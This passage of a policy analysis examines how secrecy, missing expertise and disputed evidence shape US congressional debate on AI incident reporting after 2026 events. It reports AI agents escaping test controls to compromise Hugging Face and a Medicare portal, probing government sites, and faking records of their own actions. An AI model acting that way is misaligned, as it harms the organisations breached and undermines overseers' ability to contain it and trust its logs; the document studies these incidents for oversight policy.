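On a pessimistic forecast, investigations by the new majority will harden party lines. Democrats have promised inquiries into AI companies, surveillance, Nvidia and the White House's ties to the industry. Senator Ed Markey joked that they would need "to plant new forests" for all the subpoenas, Lau and colleagues reported. House Democrats are already examining whether Nvidia holdings linked to Howard Lutnick's family affected his decisions as commerce secretary. Republicans who might accept an audit law will find it harder to negotiate with people accusing their president's cabinet of corruption. The 2028 presidential election also gives Democrats a reason to leave the issue unresolved, because it helps them.

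The optimistic forecast is based on the pressure both parties face. Most Republican voters share the hostility to data centres, and Republican senators saw Jon Husted lose his Ohio seat after the party's own Senate campaign committee had called data centres an "anchor" around his neck. The FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November. Some business leaders also want a law. The Leadership Now Project, which represents them, has called for compulsory incident reports and a federal power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

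History suggests that Congress can investigate a president and bargain with him at the same time. In *Divided We Govern* (1991), David Mayhew counted major laws and high-profile investigations from 1946 to 1990 and found that both were about as common under divided government as when one party held the presidency and both chambers of Congress. The parties were less hostile then, but more recently, House Democrats impeached Trump on 18 December 2019, and the next day the House approved his trade agreement with Mexico and Canada by 385 votes to 41.

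The two parties probably won't agree on a broad testing law, but they probably can agree on narrower measures, such as incident reports or a statute for CAISI. Trump badly wanted the trade agreement in 2019, and Democrats could support it after winning changes to the text. On AI, he has most clearly wanted Congress to end separate state rules, but Trahan's latest outline would keep the strictest of them.

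## How do secrecy, missing expertise and disputed evidence hinder agreement?

Republicans and Democrats may find incident reporting easier to agree on than most AI measures, partly because of events in 2026. AI agents repeatedly reached computer systems that their developers had not meant them to reach. Developers often found out late, and in at least one case OpenAI then waited weeks to tell the affected organisation.

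Members of Congress had trouble judging these events for four reasons. Developers hold most of the facts about their models, and the government classifies much of what it learns. Few legislators or staff can assess technical evidence, and the experts who can often disagree about what it means. A reporting law would help supply the missing facts, but it would not give staff technical expertise or resolve disagreements between experts.

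### Who learned of the 2026 incidents, and when?

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is the company's account of the July breach. During internal tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face and in the company's own research network. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to an outside review cited in MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*.

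Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI knew that its own models were behind it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered its role when it contacted Hugging Face after an internal investigation. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. Two days later, a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, Trump's top technology adviser, had been briefed, according to CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*.

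The Australian case began earlier and took much longer to become public. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got past blocks on a portal that publishes statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It reached some non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November.

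On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also interacted with American government websites in unexpected ways. Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026) adds that Transluce, an independent research laboratory, found that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the Education Department's civil rights office.

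| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal | US government websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 11–13 July | 18 June | Summer 2026 |
| When OpenAI knew | About 20 July | By 12 August | During a review that followed the July breach |
| When the organisation affected knew | By 16 July, without OpenAI's help | 11 September, from an email sent the day before | In the weeks before 25 September, from OpenAI |
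| When central government knew | By 23 July | Signals intelligence agency, 15 September; prime minister's office, 19 September | Not publicly known |
| When the public knew of OpenAI's role | 21 July | 24 September | 25 September |

No public record suggests that Congress learned of any of these events before the public did. Senator Josh Hawley opened his investigation on 10 September, seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. The same day, Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cyber security agencies enough information to assess its models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

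Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests, some dating back to April. Meta made a similar disclosure.

### What only the developers can see

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI gave notice of the Medicare breach 84 days after it happened. Up to 55 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, and at least 29 more before it told anyone in Australia. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts first but now thought it better to report partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

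Outside investigators depend on the developer for access. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the Hugging Face breach, but only the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's own report showed that it had missed or failed to act on warning signs weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The outside review therefore excluded much of the period in which OpenAI might have prevented the breach, and the public knows about the warning signs because OpenAI chose to publish them.

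Transluce did better despite having no invitation, because it found traces of the agents' activity on the open web. It reported suspicious activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and at websites in five states, but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI. An outsider can sometimes see that an agent visited a website, but usually needs the developer's records to prove whose agent it was.

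Developers do not always know what their own models have done either. In late July a reporter asked Sam Altman whether OpenAI's models might have hacked other systems. "I mean there could be, yeah", he answered, according to The Free Press Journal's *'I Mean There Could Be, Yeah'*. The Medicare breach had happened over a month earlier, but OpenAI apparently had not yet found it. By October the company had notified more than 100 organisations and was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data. The $10 million that Congress allowed the federal AI institute for fiscal 2024 would pay for less than 20 days of that search.

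The agents' own records may also be misleading. METR and Redwood found successfully faked records of agents' actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, though they described the faking as small-scale. A law that gives inspectors a developer's logs would not by itself guarantee that they see an accurate account.

These gaps let legislators reach different conclusions without ignoring the evidence. One may see a company that investigated itself at great expense and confessed. Another may agree with *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) that developers still largely decide how to disclose incidents and what reaches officials. The ten House members of both parties who wrote to their leaders on 15 September took the second view, objecting to "self-selected public reporting", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls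 on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

### What the government keeps secret

Officials create some of the secrecy themselves. The NSA's threshold for a dangerous model is classified, so members of Congress cannot debate in public whether it is too high. The agencies that OpenAI contacted about its agents are not known to have commented publicly before 25 September. In Australia, the cyber security chief at the agency that runs Medicare wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publicise the breach without mutual consent.

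Some of this secrecy is justified. Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argued in 2025 that officials may want to keep new AI capabilities ambiguous for a while so they have time to prepare. They added that disclosing some intelligence would reveal the government's sources or methods. But they warned that excessive secrecy could cause mistrust abroad and keep civil society from responding to the risks.

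Classified briefings can help the parties agree. In March 2024 the House Energy and Commerce Committee received one about TikTok on the same day it voted unanimously for a bill to ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. Members of both parties had the same information and could ask questions in private. The briefing doesn't fully explain the vote, because many members already distrusted the owner.

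A decision that rests on secret evidence is much harder to defend. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, asked the intelligence agencies to declassify what senators had heard about TikTok so that the public could judge it. A legislator who votes for model testing because of a classified result has the same problem explaining the vote to voters or donors. Members can see classified material because of their office, but their staff need clearances, and few personal aides hold the highest ones. A member may therefore have to assess a technical briefing without the aide who normally explains such material.

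Senators received the first classified AI briefing for the full Senate in July 2023. The Insight Forums and a roadmap followed, but Congress passed no testing law, so access to secret information was not enough to produce one.

### Can Congress judge the evidence?

House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress is "obviously less qualified" than developers to write rules for AI, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*. He wanted a partnership with the companies. His argument better supports hiring experts than leaving the rules to industry. Developers do know more about their models, but airlines also know more about their aircraft, and Congress still makes them answer to inspectors who do not work for them.

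Congress once had more experts of its own. It created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study technical subjects and spent about $20 million a year on it by the 1990s. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw the office. The political scientist Bruce Bimber argued in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that the office stayed neutral because it had to serve committees and members of both parties. Republicans defunded it in 1995, soon after winning both chambers, partly to show that they would cut Congress's own budget.

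The office did not end technical disputes. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, later Obama's defense secretary, who concluded that a near-perfect shield against Soviet missiles was too remote a prospect to base policy on. The Defense Department asked the office to withdraw the paper, but it declined. The parties continued to argue about missile defense for decades.

Other bodies have taken over part of the Office of Technology Assessment's work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up a science and technology team in 2019, and the Congressional Research Service briefs members on AI. Also in 2019, the National Academy of Public Administration, in a review for Congress, recommended strengthening these two bodies instead of reviving the old office. Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the office, so it could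 reopen it by funding it. But a thorough assessment can take a year or more, and a report on frontier models could be out of date before a committee reads it.

A few members of Congress have technical training, such as Jay Obernolte, who has a master's degree in AI, and Bill Foster, who has a doctorate in physics. But many offices depend on fellows, who are scientists and engineers paid by outside organisations to work in Congress temporarily. TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) run these fellowships.

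The money behind fellowships can make fellows' advice look partisan. Politico's *Key Congress staffers in AI debate are funded by tech giants like Google and Microsoft* (2023) traced industry money to AI fellows through the AAAS. Another Politico article that year, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, traced other fellows' salaries to Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned about catastrophic AI risk. Members of Congress can dismiss fellows whose funders they distrust, whether those are tech companies or "doomers." Paying fellows from Congress's own budget would avoid both suspicions.

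Research suggests that expertise helps members to legislate, but there is less evidence on whether it helps them to agree. Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues, in *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (2020), found that members with more experienced staff tended to get their bills further. Effective members may also attract better staff, so this does not prove that the staff made the difference. Adam Zelizer ran a stronger test, described in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), by randomly choosing which bills members of a state legislature would be briefed on. The briefings made them more likely to cosponsor those bills. But an ordinary state bill is much easier to explain in a short briefing than a disputed test of a frontier model.

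Members of Congress who cannot check a technical claim may rely on the person making it. METR and Redwood published a 91-page report on the Hugging Face breach on 26 August. Lawmakers reacted more visibly two weeks later, when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving the industry because its leaders were not acting responsibly. His warning drew in legislators who rarely take a strong position on AI, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). The difference was partly due to timing, because Congress had just returned from its summer break. Still, a resignation is easier to understand than a technical report, though it gives legislators less guidance on what to put in a bill.

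### How experts read the same results

People with the same information about an incident can describe it very differently. OpenAI said that none of its agents' contacts with American agencies was a breach, while Transluce's head of governance spoke of "gray-area tactics", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*. In Australia, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the Medicare incident "obviously unacceptable", while his deputy, Richard Marles, called its impact "relatively minor" (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). Both descriptions can be true, because an agent that ignores a refusal is worrying even if the files it reaches are unimportant.

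American politicians made similar choices about what to emphasise. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) called the Hugging Face breach the first known case of an AI system choosing a target and completing an attack against its developer's intentions. OpenAI responded to such fears by saying that most of the activity in its wider review involved routine research tasks. Legislators who want new rules can cite the attack, while their opponents can point to the hundreds of harmless visits to public websites that probably accompanied it. Trump argued in September that the government already had enough criminal and regulatory authority over AI companies.

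#### Forecasts of more capable AI

Predictions about AI timelines also differ. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts in April and May 2026, and also asked superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. In July, forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit them, gave much earlier dates than the survey. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark was even more confident in an interview that The Decoder summarised in May.

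| Forecaster | What would have to happen | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| The institute's superforecasters | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
| Metaculus users, "general AI" | One system passes a long conversation test, assembles a model car, and does well on knowledge and programming tests | October 2032 |
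| Metaculus users, "weakly general AI" | One system passes easier tests of conversation, reading and mathematics, and plays an old video game | August 2028 |
| Clark | AI builds its own successor without human involvement | About 60 percent by the end of 2028 |

These people disagree less than the gap between 2028 and 2050 suggests, because they are predicting different things. A system could pass every Metaculus test and still be worse than a good lawyer or accountant. Clark also works for a company that benefits if people think its technology is advancing quickly, though he may be right.

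Even a single survey can support both sides. The institute's experts gave an 80 percent chance that their event would happen before 2100. If it does, they think it as likely to come before 2050 as after, so the chance of its happening by 2050 is roughly

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40 percent.

(This is approximate because it combines the median answers to two separate questions.) One legislator can truthfully say that the typical expert does not expect such a system until mid-century, and another that experts see a 40 percent chance of one within 24 years. Most people would think that chance high enough to prepare for.

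Recent benchmark results also suggest that the institute's median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress, according to another of its 2026 reports, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute had seen similar underestimates in a tournament it ran in 2022, where superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

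This is a good reason to expect faster progress on tests than the median expert does, but a weaker reason to move the 2050 date by any particular number of years. A model can do very well on a test and still fail at work that needs long experience or contact with other people, and a cautious legislator could fairly point to that difference. But anyone who cites 2050 as a reason to wait should also mention that the people who produced the figure think their experts have been too conservative.

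#### Could scientists settle it?

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, distinguishes between producing evidence, summarising it and reaching a consensus on it. Scientists already produce a lot of evidence, and the International Scientific Report on AI, by 96 experts, summarises it. But he found no established process for reaching a consensus. He proposed that NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, try one modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors work by discussion instead of voting, use fixed terms for degrees of likelihood, and record dissent.

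Such a process would make it harder to present one researcher's opinion as settled science. Bommasani concedes that the conference's close ties to industry could raise suspicion, but thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage this. The climate panel is a less encouraging model for American politics, because Republicans and Democrats still disagree sharply about climate policy even though the panel has issued six full assessments since 1988.

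### Would reporting and briefings help?

#### Incident reports

OpenAI adopted its own reporting rules on 16 September. An Australian official's email cites press reports that the company would publish incident reports within six business days if they were ready, or 12 if they needed a minor investigation. Cases affecting a third party go on a "Slow Track" instead. Delay is sound security practice when an early announcement could help attackers before the owner has repaired the weakness, but the public may learn last about the incidents with outside victims. OpenAI published six reports on 16 September and did not include the Medicare breach, which it had recorded at least five weeks earlier.

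A legal deadline would have helped only partly. If the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour rule had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 15 August, 26 days before it emailed Australia. But the rule would not have made OpenAI notice the breach any sooner. To do that, Congress would have to require better monitoring, which costs developers more than filing a report. An American law might also have directed the report to the US government, leaving the Australian government to find out some other way.

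Agencies also have to read the reports they receive. OpenAI's email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Officials initially marked the incident as low-impact, which probably slowed it further. If Congress required a report for every unexpected visit to a website, American agencies could receive thousands and miss the important ones, but a threshold of serious harm would exclude near misses. Australia is considering a compulsory reporting scheme, which OpenAI said it would welcome.

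#### Sharing threat information

CSET wanted agencies to tell developers which foreign groups are trying to steal their models, and developers to tell agencies how customers are trying to misuse them. It suggested doing this through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a federal programme that works with companies on cyber threats, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It also raised the idea of an information-sharing centre for AI, like those that banks and power companies already have. That idea is not partisan, since the bipartisan Senate working group had suggested such a centre in 2024 and Trump's AI Action Plan called for one in 2025.

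AI developers have reasons to withhold information. CSET expects them to guard new capabilities from competitors and to worry that reporting harm will damage their reputation. They may also fear that regulators or plaintiffs' lawyers will use what they share against them. Congress addressed a similar fear in 2015 by legally protecting companies that share cyber threat data, but it let that law lapse for six weeks in the autumn of 2025 before renewing it temporarily. Protecting AI developers in the same way would encourage them to share more, but it could also make it harder for victims to sue, when Hawley and other critics of the industry want to make it easier.

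Confidential sharing also does little to inform Congress. If laboratories tell the NSA about an incident and the NSA classifies the report, most members will learn nothing from it. To inform legislators as well, a scheme would need to provide regular unclassified summaries and give committee members from both parties access to the classified details.

#### The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

The House members who formed the new caucus on 19 November want Congress to be better informed. They plan to bring developers, independent experts and officials together to brief members and staff after a significant incident, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026). They will also connect offices with outside experts and give members outside the relevant committees a way to contribute.

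The AI safety caucus has a broad membership, but Republicans are a minority. They make up seven of its 26 founding members, which Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, considers notable given the White House's opposition to regulation. Including the three co-chairs, the caucus has 29 members, eight of them Republicans. Members range from Obernolte to Greg Casar and Ro Khanna, both of whom want to ban superintelligence. Jim Himes of the Intelligence Committee and Zoe Lofgren, in line to chair the Science Committee, could share what they learn with people who have formal powers.

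The caucus cannot compel a developer to attend or hand over records. Caucuses have had no budget or staff of their own since 1995, when House Republicans ended that arrangement and closed the technology office. Lau and colleagues report that members will use their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community to find out what caused an incident. That may work quickly when people want to talk, but a company under investigation will have less reason to. If the caucus had existed in July, it could have questioned Altman after the Hugging Face breach, but it could not have learned of the Medicare breach from him if OpenAI had not yet found it.

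### How much disagreement would remain?

Two people who accept the same fact may still draw different conclusions from it because they started with different beliefs. The two legislators in the earlier example put the chance of an AI disaster at 1 percent and 20 percent. If they agree that an incident like the Hugging Face breach is five times as likely in a world heading for disaster as in one that is not, then under Bayes' rule each should multiply the odds of disaster by five. The last column shows the effect of much stronger evidence, which would multiply the odds by 1,000.

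| | Before | After the incident | After much stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less worried legislator | 1% | 5% | 91% |
| More worried legislator | 20% | 56% | 99.6% |

Both legislators become more worried after the incident, but the gap between them grows from 19 percentage points to 51. They nearly agree only when the evidence is overwhelming, and by then the disaster may be hard to prevent.

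Experts have also remained far apart after sharing their evidence. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics read and debate each other's arguments. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25 percent to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1 percent to 0.12 percent. The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so legislators with less settled views might change their minds more. The debate also took place before the incidents of 2026.

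In Congress, Obernolte and Lori Trahan both signed the letter of 15 September, which relied on METR and Redwood's findings and called for immediate legislation. Yet they remained divided over preemption in their own bill. More facts about the Hugging Face breach would not settle that disagreement, because it depends on how much each trusts the federal government and the states.

Steve Bannon and Ron Wyden are a similar case, though they agree on more than the facts. The Korea Times' *Trump's tech ties blamed for AI inaction by MAGA Republicans, Democrats* (2026) reports that both blamed Trump's ties to the technology industry for his limited response to the breaches. Bannon describes himself as "anti-administrative state" but wanted "at least a rudimentary framework" of regulation. Wyden also objected to Republican efforts to block state AI laws.

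Shared facts would probably help most with narrower questions, such as how often agents leave their test environments, how quickly developers notice, and whether a 30-day review finds flaws that the company missed. Many legislators have no strong view on these questions, and the answers would affect whether they thought a particular rule was worth the burden. Facts would do much less to settle who should write the rules, or how much risk the country should accept to stay ahead of China.
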